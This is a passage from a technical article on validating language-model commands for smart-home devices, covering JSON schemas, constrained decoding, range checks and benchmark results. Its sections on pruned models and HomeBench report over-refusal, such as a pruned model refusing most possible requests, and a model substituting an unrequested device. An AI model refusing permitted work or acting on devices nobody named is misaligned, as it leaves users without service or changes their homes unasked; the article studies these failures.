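            "kind": {"type": "string", "enum": ["command"]},
            "device": {"type": "string", "enum": ["bedroom_ac"]},
            "action": {"type": "string", "enum": ["set"]},
            "parameters": {
              "type": "object",
              "properties": {
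                "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cool", "heat"]},
                "setpoint_c": {"type": "integer",
                               "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30}
              },
              "required": ["mode", "setpoint_c"],
              "additionalProperties": false
            }
          },
          "required": ["kind", "device", "action", "parameters"],
          "additionalProperties": false
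        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "kind": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cannot_do", "ask_user"]},
            "message": {"type": "string"}
          },
          "required": ["kind", "message"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model can now answer the request for 35 °C like this:

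```json
{
  "result": {
    "kind": "ask_user",
    "message": "The bedroom unit only goes up to 30 °C. Set it to 30?"
  }
}
```

The prompt should also explain when to use each form, because the schema allows a refusal but doesn't make one likely. This option is separate from the `refusal` field in OpenAI's responses, which reports that a model declined a request for safety reasons, and a request to warm a bedroom gives it no such reason.

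Alternatively, the developer can leave the range out of the schema and have a validator enforce it. If the model then writes 35, the validator can reject it and give the exact reason. This works well for numbers, as long as the validator is in place.

### How masking shifts the odds

Even when the format includes a refusal option, masking can make the model choose it too rarely. Masking checks only whether each token leaves some valid ending possible, not how probable that ending is.

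*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The model gives all 32 strings the same probability, but the grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1, so each of these 17 strings should be generated 1 time in 17. But the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 is generated half the time.

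The same effect can suppress a refusal. Suppose that, for the 35 °C request, the model starts a command with probability 0.7 and a refusal or question with probability 0.3. If it starts a command, it would write 35 in 95% of cases and a permitted number in 5%. Valid commands then have a total probability of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so refusals and questions should make up 0.3 / 0.335 ≈ 90% of valid outputs. With masking they make up only 30%, because the mask allows both kinds of answer at the start and rules out 35 only after the model has begun a command.

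The undistorted target distribution gives invalid outputs zero probability and rescales the model's probabilities for complete valid outputs so they sum to one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that sampling from this distribution token by token requires weighting each token's probability by the model's chance of completing a valid output after that token. Calculating that chance exactly is impractical, so researchers use approximations, such as generating several candidates and reweighting them.

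A developer can also reduce the problem by reordering the fields, since services such as OpenAI's and Google's write them in the order of the schema. If an unrestricted field for the requested temperature comes before `result`, the model writes 35 there before choosing between a command and a refusal. Ordinary code can then compare that number with the final setpoint.

### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

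*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML. It found that models reasoned significantly worse under format restrictions, and that stricter formats generally led to a larger decline. Will Kurt of dottxt replied that the decline came from poor prompts, too little context and badly designed schemas.

Geng and colleagues then reran three of the tasks with prompts from Kurt's reply and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model answered in JSON objects with a reasoning field followed by a result field. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1% without masking and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. On a task of joining the last letters of names, masking raised accuracy from 50.7% to as much as 54.0%. Masking did not lower accuracy here and may have improved it slightly.

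*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) offers an explanation for the apparent conflict. The study separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, using ten models, four formats and tasks in mathematics, science, logic and writing. Across the six models with publicly available weights, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by only another 1.6. Geng and colleagues tested only the effect of adding masking, so their comparison would have missed most of this loss.

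Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, showed little or no loss when prompted for a format. Masking for JSON also did them little harm. But when the engine forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it often wrote a placeholder sentence instead of a calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON. This is a good reason to write device commands in a format the model already handles well.

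*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that requesting a format can leave a strong model unaffected but badly hurt a weaker one. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The effect on weaker models matters for homes, where a developer may want to run a small model locally, such as the Qwen models Masood and colleagues tested.

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their figures to function calling, where the format is part of the correct answer and not just a way to present it. A request for 24 °C also needs far less reasoning than a competition mathematics problem. The effect is more likely to matter for a request such as "keep the bedroom comfortable tonight but use as little electricity as possible", which requires the model to plan before it writes a command.

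For such requests, the model can reason first and format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then format the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Hidden reasoning before the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Anthropic's service applies the grammar only to the final answer, so the model can reason freely beforehand. But Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

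None of these methods ensures that the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of values separately from compliance with the schema. Wu and colleagues similarly found that correctly formatted output did not always give the correct action in buildings.

### The cost in time

Constrained decoding takes time to compile the schema once and to compute the mask at every token. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function-call schemas, Outlines took a median of 3.5 seconds to compile a schema, llama.cpp 0.05 seconds and Guidance almost no time. Each token took 15 milliseconds without constraints, 30 with Outlines or llama.cpp, and 6 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it inserts text that the format fully determines, such as field names, without running the model. At these speeds, a 40-token command would take about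 0.7 seconds without constraints, 0.5 with Guidance and nearly 5 with Outlines.

Later engines reduced this overhead further. *XGrammar* (2024) checks most tokens in advance, leaving only context-dependent ones to check during generation. Its compilation is slow when the available functions keep changing, as they would if a bedroom unit's temperature function became unavailable in fan-only mode. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reusing parts of earlier grammars. When each request had a different random set of 100 functions, the engine could never reuse a whole grammar, but it could reuse about 80% of the parts. On a set of function-calling conversations, compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. Total response time was within 6% of unconstrained generation.

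The comparisons between engines need some caution because Li and colleagues built XGrammar-2 and some of Geng's co-authors develop Guidance. In Li and colleagues' tests, llguidance, the engine inside Guidance, added from about 0.25 to more than 1 millisecond per token, depending on the function-call format. It also produced empty outputs with one small model.

With a commercial service, users mostly notice the delay on the first request with a new schema, when the service compiles the schema into a grammar. Anthropic allows up to 180 seconds for compilation and keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure or the set of functions forces a new compilation, but changing a description does not. A developer can send a test request for each schema when the system starts, so that users don't have to wait for compilation when they first give a command.

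## Checking the device, the action and the value before sending

A command in the right format can still name a device that the home does not have, an action that the device does not support, or a value outside its range. The validator checks commands against the capability descriptors and determines how each one is handled. In *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt (2026) calls the validator a gatekeeper. The thesis describes a voice assistant that runs entirely inside the home and uses deterministic code to validate the model's output. It also discusses the trade-off between safety and flexibility in this validation.

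### The steps of the check

For the bedroom air conditioner, a simple validator works through these steps. If any of the first six fails, the validator skips to the last.

1. It parses the text as JSON and checks that the fields `device`, `action` and `parameters` are there, with no others.
2. It looks up the device. The home's list contains `bedroom_ac` but not `kitchen_ac`.
3. It looks up the action in that device's descriptor, which has `turn_on`, `turn_off` and `set` but not `open`.
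4. It checks the name of each parameter. The descriptor has `setpoint_c` but not `temperature`.
5. It checks the type and unit. The value 24 is a number and "24 degrees" is text. The field name fixes the unit as degrees Celsius.
6. It checks the value against the permitted range, step or list. A setpoint of 24 passes, while 35 and 24.5 fail.
7. It sends the command, refuses it, changes the value to the nearest permitted one (clamping), or asks the user.

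The lookups should require an exact match. A validator that accepts the closest name might change `kitchen_ac` to `bedroom_ac` and cool the wrong room. The code also needs a rule for missing parameters, because a `set` command with an empty parameter list would otherwise pass every check and change nothing.

JSON text can contain the same field twice, for example a setpoint of 24 followed by a setpoint of 35, and programs differ in which value they keep. The dispatcher should therefore receive the values that the validator checked, not the model's original text.

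Step 5 can only check the unit that the format declares. If someone used to Fahrenheit asks for 72 degrees and the model copies the number, the range check happens to catch the mistake because 72 is above the maximum of 30. It would miss the same mistake on a device with a wider range, such as a simulated water heater in the tests by Masood and colleagues that accepts 30 to 100 °C. A request for a bath at 100 °F (about 38 °C) could produce a valid command for 100 °C.

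Some systems also have the model consult the descriptor first. *SMH-Bench*, for instance, prompts the model to query a device's capabilities and status before sending a command. This should reduce failed commands, but the model can still misread the answer, so the check afterwards is still necessary.

### Refusing, clamping or asking

Suppose that the schema leaves out the range, so the validator receives the number the model would naturally write. Clamping and refusal then lead to different results:

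| What the person wants | Value in the command | With clamping | With refusal and a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 °C | 31 | 30 °C | the person accepts 30 °C |
| five degrees more than the present 27 °C | 32 | 30 °C | the person accepts 30 °C |
| 72 °F, about 22 °C | 72 | 30 °C | the person gives the temperature in Celsius |
| 19 °C, but speech recognition outputs "ninety" | 90 | 30 °C | the person repeats the number |

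Clamping works well in the first two rows and avoids asking the person a question. In the last two, it heats the room to 30 °C when the person wanted it comfortable or cool. The validator cannot reliably distinguish these cases because it receives only a number above 30.

Clamping also turns any value above a device's range into its highest setting, which is often the most hazardous one the descriptor permits. If a model adds a zero and sends an oven 1,800 °C instead of 180 °C, clamping changes the value to 250 °C, the oven's maximum.

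Masood and colleagues' answer key for one of their test sets requires a refusal for any out-of-range value and never accepts a clamped one, even for relative requests such as raising a setting by a stated amount. Their earlier example of a balcony light at 150% shows how models behave without such a rule, but it is a slightly unfair test of refusal because the prompt asked for device calls and "nothing else", so the three Qwen models had no permitted way to decline.

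A blanket ban on clamping may be too strict for a real home. A volume of 102 on a scale of 100 is hardly worth asking the user about, and nobody may be available to answer when a scheduled command runs at 3 a.m. Clamping is reasonable when the value is only slightly out of range, the limit is harmless, and the assistant tells the user which value it set. The assistant should reject out-of-range values for an oven or a water heater.

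A validator can also return its refusal to the model, which then tries again. Masood and colleagues reproduced AdaHome, an assistant from another research group, whose retry message lists the errors and tells the model to answer again using only that home's devices, settings and values, with no option to give up. AdaHome correctly handled only 2% of the requests it should have refused because the home's records lacked necessary information. The retry message is probably not the only cause, since AdaHome's planning prompts don't mention refusal either. A safer message would state that `kitchen_ac` does not exist and tell the model to inform the user rather than pick another device.

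### How often a valid command is the wrong one

Wu and colleagues measured how often a model's commands pass such checks and how often they are correct. Each request to their system, SmartIntent, is a JSON record containing the person's instruction, its language and the state of the home. The state lists each device's room, current settings, supported actions and permitted values. The model and the validator therefore work from the same record.

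Only the list of commands in the reply can reach a device. Writing "I will also unlock the front door" in the message to the user does not unlock the door. The scoring rules treat a reply that both asks for clarification and contains commands as invalid. This avoids, for example, turning off a light while asking the user which one to turn off. Before sending a command, the software checks the schema, the device, the action and the parameters.

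The test set has 2,000 cases, divided almost equally between Chinese, English and French. It includes clear commands, questions about a device's state, vague requests, requests that fit several devices, requests for missing devices and irrelevant remarks. For each case, a program first generated a home with simulated devices and chose the correct answer, and a language model then put the request into words. This order kept the language model from introducing errors into the answer key.

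| Model | Format | Clarification | Device | Action and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98.8% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 99.8% | 86.8% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.0% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B, fine-tuned | 91.6% | 56.9% | 55.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.6% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 99.4% | 76.7% | 74.7% | 77.4% |

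The clarification score measures whether the model chose correctly between acting, answering and asking. When a device is missing, the device and action scores count a reply as correct if it asks for clarification and sends nothing.

The base version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, almost always wrote the correct format but handled the device correctly in less than two-thirds of cases. Fine-tuning it on only 1,000 Chinese examples of the task closed much of this gap and also improved results in English and French. The fine-tuned model came within two percentage points of the much larger Qwen3.6-27B on both devices and actions.

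Fine-tuning did not help every model. Gemma-4-E2B became worse on most measures, partly because it began to add explanations around the JSON. Constrained decoding would have blocked that text, but the model also became worse at choosing devices, which suggests that the format was not the only problem.

After fine-tuning, Qwen almost always withheld commands when a user asked for a missing device or made an irrelevant remark. Most of its remaining errors were in requests that the home could carry out, where it had to choose a device, an action and a value together. A validator accepts many of these errors because a command to the wrong lamp is often still valid.

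The action scores are also somewhat generous. A temperature can be off by 0.5 degrees and a brightness by 5 points. For vague requests, any change in the right direction counts as correct, so a command that takes a room from 28 °C to 16 °C would pass for "a bit cooler". If the model sends the correct command along with an unwanted one to a second device, the device score drops but the action score does not. This helps to explain how the base model could score higher on actions than on devices.

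#### Speed and energy on local hardware

Wu and colleagues then ran the small models on a cluster of five ordinary machines, including two desktop computers with graphics cards and an Apple M4. They used two sets of 50 Chinese requests, one with short device lists and one with longer ones. In this test, they counted output as valid if it was JSON that followed the schema and contained only existing devices, supported actions and permitted parameters, even if the command would cool the wrong bedroom.

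The fine-tuned Qwen model produced valid output for 98.0% of requests with short device lists and 96.0% of those with long ones. The base model's rates were 83.1% and 86.0%, so a validator would have rejected about one in six or seven of its replies. Fine-tuning increased the average response time by 10.9% for short lists, to 1.55 seconds, and by 16.6% for long lists, to 2.97 seconds. It reduced energy use by 18.4% and 5.2%, respectively. A request with a short list used about 0.08 watt-hours above the machines' idle consumption, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for about 30 seconds.

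Letting the fine-tuned model reason before answering added at most 1.6 percentage points of valid output and increased response time by 58% to 118%. Reasoning reduced the base model's valid output by 19.1 points with short lists and 27.6 with long ones. Gemma without fine-tuning was about twice as fast as the fine-tuned Qwen, but only 82% to 88% of its output was valid. These times don't include the operation of a physical device.

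The gap between the 98.0% for valid output and the 85.1% for correct actions suggests that once a model has learned a home's format and inventory, most of its mistakes will pass the validator. The two figures come from different test sets, so the gap is only a rough measure of the errors a validator misses.

### Requests that the home cannot carry out

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test built around impossible requests. It has 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and more than 170,000 requests. To create an impossible request, a program chose a device that was not in the room or a function that the device lacked, and GPT-3.5 phrased the request as a sentence. The correct answer to such a request is `error_input`.

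The test portion contains 6,187 possible and 6,765 impossible requests for a single device. Another 4,072 requests mix possible and impossible operations, with an average of about six per request. Two much smaller groups involve several operations that are all possible or all impossible. A model succeeds only if every operation in a request is right. These are some of the results with four worked examples in the prompt:

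| Model | Possible, one device | Impossible, one device | Mixed, several devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.96% | 14.07% | 0.49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.24% | 69.33% | 5.38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.27% | 35.77% | 2.95% |
| Gemma2-27B | 79.44% | 11.06% | 0.81% |
| GPT-4o | 74.25% | 87.10% | 23.35% |
| o3-mini | 83.77% | 88.36% | 38.49% |

Models that were better at carrying out possible requests were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. Gemma2-27B did better than GPT-4o on possible requests but rejected only 11% of impossible ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected about half as many impossible requests as the 32-billion-parameter one. The worked examples made a large difference. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B never rejected an impossible single-device request.

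Scores on mixed requests are low partly because every operation in a request must succeed. On the benchmark's F1 measure, which gives credit for each correct operation, o3-mini scored 85.6% on these requests. If each of 6.2 operations succeeded independently at that rate, all of them would succeed about 38% of the time (0.856 to the power 6.2), which is close to the observed figure.

Li and colleagues also examined the errors of GPT-4o. Sometimes it formatted text incorrectly, such as by putting quotation marks around a mode, and sometimes it sent a command to an air purifier that the store room did not have. A validator can catch both errors. When asked to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, however, the model set it to 20 instead of 25. Checking the command against a descriptor would not catch this error because 20 is an allowed volume. The model also refused to set a bedroom light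 to 50% because the light was off, although the command was possible. A validator can't fix that error because it never receives a command.

The researchers tried to shorten the prompt by retrieving only the rooms that seemed relevant. For single-device requests, about three-quarters of the searches missed the necessary information. Qwen2.5-7B then did worse on possible requests but better at refusing impossible ones. It probably refused more often because the search had left the device out of the prompt, so part of the improvement came from failed retrieval.

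The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work has largely solved the benchmark in its original wording. Masood and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on an adapted version, and it scored 99.8% on the requests they had left unchanged. However, the training and test requests share homes and sentence patterns. The same model scored 77.1% on requests that GPT-5 had rewritten to express only a goal, such as a complaint that the kitchen is too bright. Masood and colleagues also removed requests with faulty answers, including some whose supposedly correct command had an out-of-range value. A system that properly checked the range would have lost points on those in the original benchmark.

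### Room, device and function in turn

Jin and colleagues used HomeBench to test a system called DS-IA, which has two stages. In the first, a language model compares the request with the state of the home and classifies it as valid, invalid or mixed. It rejects invalid requests at once. In the second stage, the model writes commands for the rest, and ordinary code checks each one in three steps:

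1. The room exists.
2. The device exists in that room.
3. The device supports the requested function.

If any step fails, the code replaces that command with an error marker and continues with the others. In the paper's example, a person asks for three things at once: to lock the front door, to switch on a reading lamp in the bedroom, and to run a dehumidifier in the kitchen at 50%. The kitchen has no dehumidifier, so DS-IA turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports the missing device.

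None of the three checks covers parameter values. They would accept a setpoint of 35 °C, or even 350 °C, for the bedroom unit, because the bedroom exists, it has an air conditioner, and the unit can set a temperature. The first stage does not check values either, since its prompt covers only the room, the device and the action. HomeBench was unlikely to reveal this omission, because its impossible requests are impossible due to missing devices and functions.

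With Qwen-2.5-7B as the language model, the results were:

| Type of request | Model with four examples | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, one device | 66.96% | 50.40% |
| Impossible, one device | 14.07% | 87.04% |
| Possible, several devices | 37.55% | 50.00% |
| Impossible, several devices | 0.00% | 38.46% |
| Mixed, several devices | 0.49% | 24.49% |
| All requests | 29.98% | 58.56% |

DS-IA raised the rejection rate for single devices by 73 percentage points, but it also lost about a quarter of the model's successes on ordinary single-device requests, which Jin and colleagues call a "slight recall loss".

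Whether it is a good exchange depends on how often people ask for something impossible. If a share *x* of single-device requests is impossible, the success rates in per cent are

plain model: 66.96(1 − *x*) + 14.07*x*

DS-IA: 50.40(1 − *x*) + 87.04*x*

The two are equal when *x* is about 18.5%. In HomeBench, 52% of the single-device test requests are impossible, so DS-IA does far better. In a household where 5% of requests are impossible, the plain model would succeed about 64% of the time and DS-IA about 52%. This calculation counts all failures equally, but for a lock or an oven, a needless refusal usually does less harm than a command to the wrong device.

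The comparison has some weaknesses. The plain model's figures match Li and colleagues' to two decimal places, so they probably come from that paper rather than a new run. Jin and colleagues describe a set of 2,500 requests, while Li and colleagues tested on 17,366. At HomeBench's proportions, only about 14 of the 2,500 requests would include several impossible operations, so the 38.46% rests on very few cases.

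They also list an overall success rate of 1.77% for SAGE, the earlier agent from Rivkin and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with SAGE's success rates of 48.63% on possible and 29.84% on impossible single-device requests, which make up most of the benchmark. Weighting SAGE's results by HomeBench's mix of requests gives an overall rate of about 29%.

#### Which part does the work

In an ablation, Jin and colleagues removed the first stage to measure its contribution. On 1,000 tasks, the complete system rejected 88.69% of impossible single-device requests, compared with 83.29% without the first stage. Jin and colleagues credit the first stage with the large improvement over the plain model, but from these figures, most of the improvement appears to have come from the second stage, where ordinary code checks each command.

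The first stage also used about 3.26 million tokens. It reduced the number of calls to the second stage from 1,000 to 819, which saved about 430,000 tokens there, but the complete system still used almost twice as many tokens as the second stage alone. Jin and colleagues argue that most of the extra tokens are input, which costs less to process than generated text. A designer with a limited budget could still start with only the second stage and accept a rejection rate about five points lower.

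### Forced grounding

One of the HomeBench requests was "Set the intensity of the dehumidifiers to 0 in the store room." The home had no such dehumidifier. In the run that Jin and colleagues recorded, SAGE produced this command:

```text
study_room.dehumidifiers.set_intensity(0)
```

The study did have a dehumidifier, so SAGE changed that one. This is forced grounding, in which a model substitutes an existing device for a requested one that does not exist. The requested change does not happen, and a device that nobody mentioned can end up with a different setting.

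A validator accepts this command because the study exists and has a dehumidifier, the dehumidifier has an intensity setting, and 0 is a permitted value. The command would be correct if the person had asked for the study. However complete its rules are, a check cannot distinguish the two cases if it receives only the command and the descriptors, without the person's words.

The second stage of DS-IA has the same limitation. In this case, the first stage prevented the error by checking the request against the home and rejecting the request before the model wrote a command. This is the strongest reason to include such a stage, even though its average effect in the ablation was modest.

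A cheaper option is to have the model copy the person's words for the place and the device into separate fields before it chooses a device, as with the requested temperature in the previous section. Its output might look like this:

```json
{
  "asked_room": "store room",
  "asked_device": "dehumidifiers",
  "device": "study_dehumidifier",
  "action": "set_intensity",
  "parameters": {"intensity": 0}
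}
```

Ordinary code can check that the copied words occur in the request, then look up "store room" in the home's list of names. The chosen device is in the study, so the code stops the command. These checks don't need a second call to a language model.

The comparison works less well when people use their own names for devices or don't name one at all. "The front light" may be the one in the hallway, so the list of names has to include the ones the household uses. Masood and colleagues' system can store nicknames and preferences when a user states them. With this memory, it handled 75.6% of the requests that depended on earlier conversation, compared with 27.7% without it. A request like "it's stuffy in here" doesn't mention a device, so the assistant has to infer one, and asking the user is safer if a mistake would matter.

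An assistant that asks about every command is tiresome, so it should ask only when the command is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues give the example of a bedroom with two lamps. If one is on and the other is off, "Turn on the lamp" can only sensibly mean the one that is off, and the assistant should turn it on. If both are off, it should ask which one. They tested two systems, SAGE and DS-IA, on 50 tasks with GPT-4o-mini. On clear tasks, SAGE succeeded without an unnecessary question 42.86% of the time and DS-IA 71.43%. On ambiguous tasks, both correctly asked for help 75% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 50 tasks.

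### Keeping "none of these" among the choices

Masood and colleagues designed their system, Trail, so that the model never writes a command at all. It answers three multiple-choice questions about the room, the device in that room and the operation on that device. The options come from the home's current list, with "none" added each time. The model gives every option a probability, and the program follows the most probable real option even if "none" scores higher. It then multiplies the three probabilities:

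*c* = *p*(room) × *p*(device | room) × *p*(operation | room, device)

If *c* is below 0.27, a threshold that the researchers chose on separate validation requests, Trail refuses.

Suppose that someone asks for the missing dehumidifier in the store room and the model gives these made-up probabilities:

| Room | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.85 |
| study | 0.10 |
| all other rooms | 0.05 |

The program continues with the study, which has a probability of 0.10. The device and operation are then easy to choose, with probabilities of perhaps 0.95 and 0.98. The product is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.09, so Trail refuses.

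The result depends on keeping the original probabilities. If the program removed "none" and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, the study's probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.67, the product would be about 0.62, and the command would go ahead. Constrained decoding rescales the same way when the format has no option to refuse, so later steps cannot detect the model's uncertainty.

Trail uses ordinary code to handle numbers where it can. If the request states a value, the code reads it directly and rejects it if it is out of range. For "2 degrees cooler", the code subtracts 2 from the current setting. The model chooses a value only when the request gives none, as it did earlier when Trail responded to "a bit warmer" by raising the setting from 21 to 26 °C.

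Masood and colleagues compared Trail with Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which Trail's own is based, after fine-tuning it to write commands directly. Both had to get every part of a request right:

| Test | Trail | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted HomeBench, familiar homes | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Changed homes and descriptions | 85.3% | 69.8% |
| Relative changes that may leave the range | 99.5% | 47.0% |
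| Missing information, so refusal is correct | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| Entirely new homes | 68.5% | 67.0% |

The last three rows are subsets of the second row. Direct generation was slightly better in familiar homes, but it often failed to refuse when the home's records left out a function or marked it as unknown. Trail's advantage nearly disappeared in entirely new homes, which had unfamiliar rooms and types of device. Trail took a median of 0.17 seconds per request on the adapted HomeBench, compared with 0.53 for the fine-tuned model. Masood and colleagues designed both the system and the tests of changed homes, so an independent comparison might show a smaller difference.

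A threshold cannot catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the model gives the study a probability of 0.9 when the person said "store room", Trail will send the command. Raising the threshold would stop some of these errors, but Trail would also refuse more requests that the home can carry out.

### When a high rejection rate misleads

A system can get a perfect rejection rate by refusing everything, and *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group, shows that a real model can come close to doing so. Pruning removes parts of a trained model so that it needs fewer computing resources, which is attractive for an assistant on modest hardware. The researchers pruned four Qwen models by different amounts, fine-tuned them again on smart-home data, and tested them on HomeBench and two other sets of requests.

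With Qwen3-4B, they compared refusals of possible and impossible HomeBench requests:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Possible requests refused | Impossible requests on which it withheld action |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7% | not given here |
| Half pruned, by removing layers (Angular) | 56.2% | 86.8% |
| Half pruned, by removing channels (FLAP) | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The last version rejects almost all impossible requests, but it also refuses four out of five commands that it should carry out. One possible explanation in the study is that a refusal is easier to produce than a command with the right device, action and value. A validator cannot correct this because it can only block commands that the model has written. Any report of a rejection rate should therefore include the rate of false refusals.

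The study also shows which parts of a command lose the most accuracy under pruning. In the conventional models at 50% pruning, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 percentage points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the name of the setting. A weakened model may still produce a command to set a temperature but give the wrong device or number of degrees. Operations and setting names repeat from home to home, while the device and value depend on the particular request. A validator is also weakest at checking the device and value, since another device or number is often equally valid.

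Pruning at 10% lowered accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of the eight combinations of conventional model and pruning method. The largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has many specialised parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing 70% of its experts changed average accuracy by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant.

Results for individual users can change even when the average score stays steady. As the researchers removed more of that model's experts, from none to 90%, 14.1% of the HomeBench requests changed between success and failure at least once. Among requests that mixed possible and impossible operations, 33.7% did. After replacing or compressing a model, a developer should rerun the commands that a household uses, even if the overall score is the same.

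## Settings that are valid alone and wrong together

A validator that checks each field separately can't detect when two values conflict. Suppose the command format for the bedroom air conditioner always requires a mode, a setpoint and a fan speed. Four modes, 15 setpoints and five fan speeds give 4 × 15 × 5 = 300 possible commands, all of which pass the checks described so far. But the unit ignores the setpoint in dry and fan-only modes, so 2 × 15 × 5 = 150 of these commands set a temperature that has no effect.

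The format also requires a setpoint even when the person doesn't want one, as in "just the fan, at speed 2".

### A separate form for each mode

The `anyOf` keyword, which earlier gave the model a way to refuse, can also give each mode its own list of fields:

```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cool"]},
        "setpoint_c": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30},
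        "fan_speed": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}
      },
      "required": ["mode", "setpoint_c", "fan_speed"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["heat"]},
        "setpoint_c": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 16, "maximum": 30},
        "fan_speed": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}
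      },
      "required": ["mode", "setpoint_c", "fan_speed"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["fan_only"]},
        "fan_speed": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5}
      },
      "required": ["mode", "fan_speed"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
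      "properties": {
        "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["dry"]}
      },
      "required": ["mode"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

Dry mode has no fan speed because the unit sets its own airflow in that mode. The count is now much smaller:

| Mode | Setpoints | Fan speeds | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| heat | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| fan-only | none | 5 | 5 |
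| dry | none | none | 1 |
| All modes | | | 156 |

The new schema keeps the 150 sensible commands, removes the other 150 and adds six that the old format could not express. JSON Schema can also state the rule with `if` and `then` (if the mode is cool or heat, then require a setpoint). This works only if the decoding engine enforces those keywords.

Separate forms can also have separate temperature ranges. The Daikin units have different ranges for cooling and heating. A single range covering both would have to run from 10 to 32 °C, which would allow an invalid command to cool the room to 12 °C.

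Every form requires a mode, so a command can no longer send a setpoint alone to a unit in fan-only mode. But the model now has to name a mode even when the person says only "make it 24", and a wrong guess could switch the unit from heating to cooling. The prompt therefore needs to include the current mode.

With constrained decoding, the mode should come first in each form. If the setpoint came first and the model wrote one, the mask would allow only the cool or heat mode, and a request for the fan alone could start the heating. The schema still needs the option, described earlier, to ask a question for requests such as "fan only, at 24 degrees".

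#### The same idea as a state machine

King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Thoughtful Things*, described devices in a similar way, but with a state machine, which lists a device's modes and the permitted moves between them. Each mode has a template of the settings and sensor readings that matter in it. Their thermostat has four modes (heat, cool, fan and off), and the setpoint appears only in the templates for heat and cool. A command is valid if it meets three conditions:

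1. The device can move from its current mode to the new one.
2. The new mode's template contains every setting in the command.
3. Each value is within its range.

A schema for a single command cannot express the first condition, because that condition depends on the device's current mode. An engineer could use the condition to forbid switching directly from heating to cooling, for example, although King and colleagues' thermostat allows every mode change.

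King and colleagues ran small language models, with 2 and 2.7 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi and checked each output against this description. If an output failed the check, the software left the device unchanged and logged the error without alerting the user. This protects the device, but the user has to notice that nothing happened. During training, the models began to write commands that changed the thermostat's setpoint without naming a mode. King and colleagues count these commands as valid, though they make sense only if the thermostat is already heating or cooling.

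The researchers also used the templates to generate 200 random valid states for each device, and had GPT-4 write a matching command and explanation for each state. Because the same templates were used to check the finished model, the initial training examples and the checks relied on the same definition of what the thermostat can do.

### Twenty-five settings in one plan

Combinations are harder to manage when a model plans many settings together. Men and colleagues, who work mainly at the appliance maker Midea, built AirAgent to plan air conditioner settings this way. One model extracts facts about the household from speech, such as a grandmother's cold. Another combines these facts with weather data, indoor sensor readings and the air conditioner's state. It then writes a plan with 25 dimensions, subject to more than 20 constraints. The plan includes the mode, temperature, fan speed, feel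 of the airflow, and four kinds of air treatment and how often each should run.

The descriptor that supposedly guarantees executable decisions lists the unit's functions as capability tags such as "sterilize", "purify" and "fresh-air". A tag can stop the model from using a function that the unit lacks, but it doesn't indicate which functions work together.

The scoring rubric gives 100 points to each plan:

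| Part of the plan | Points |
|---|---|
| Fresh air, purification, humidification and sterilisation | 40 |
| Stated reasoning and overall plan | 17 |
| Mode, temperature and fan speed | 15 |
| Running intervals for air treatment | 12 |
| Health advice for the user | 10 |
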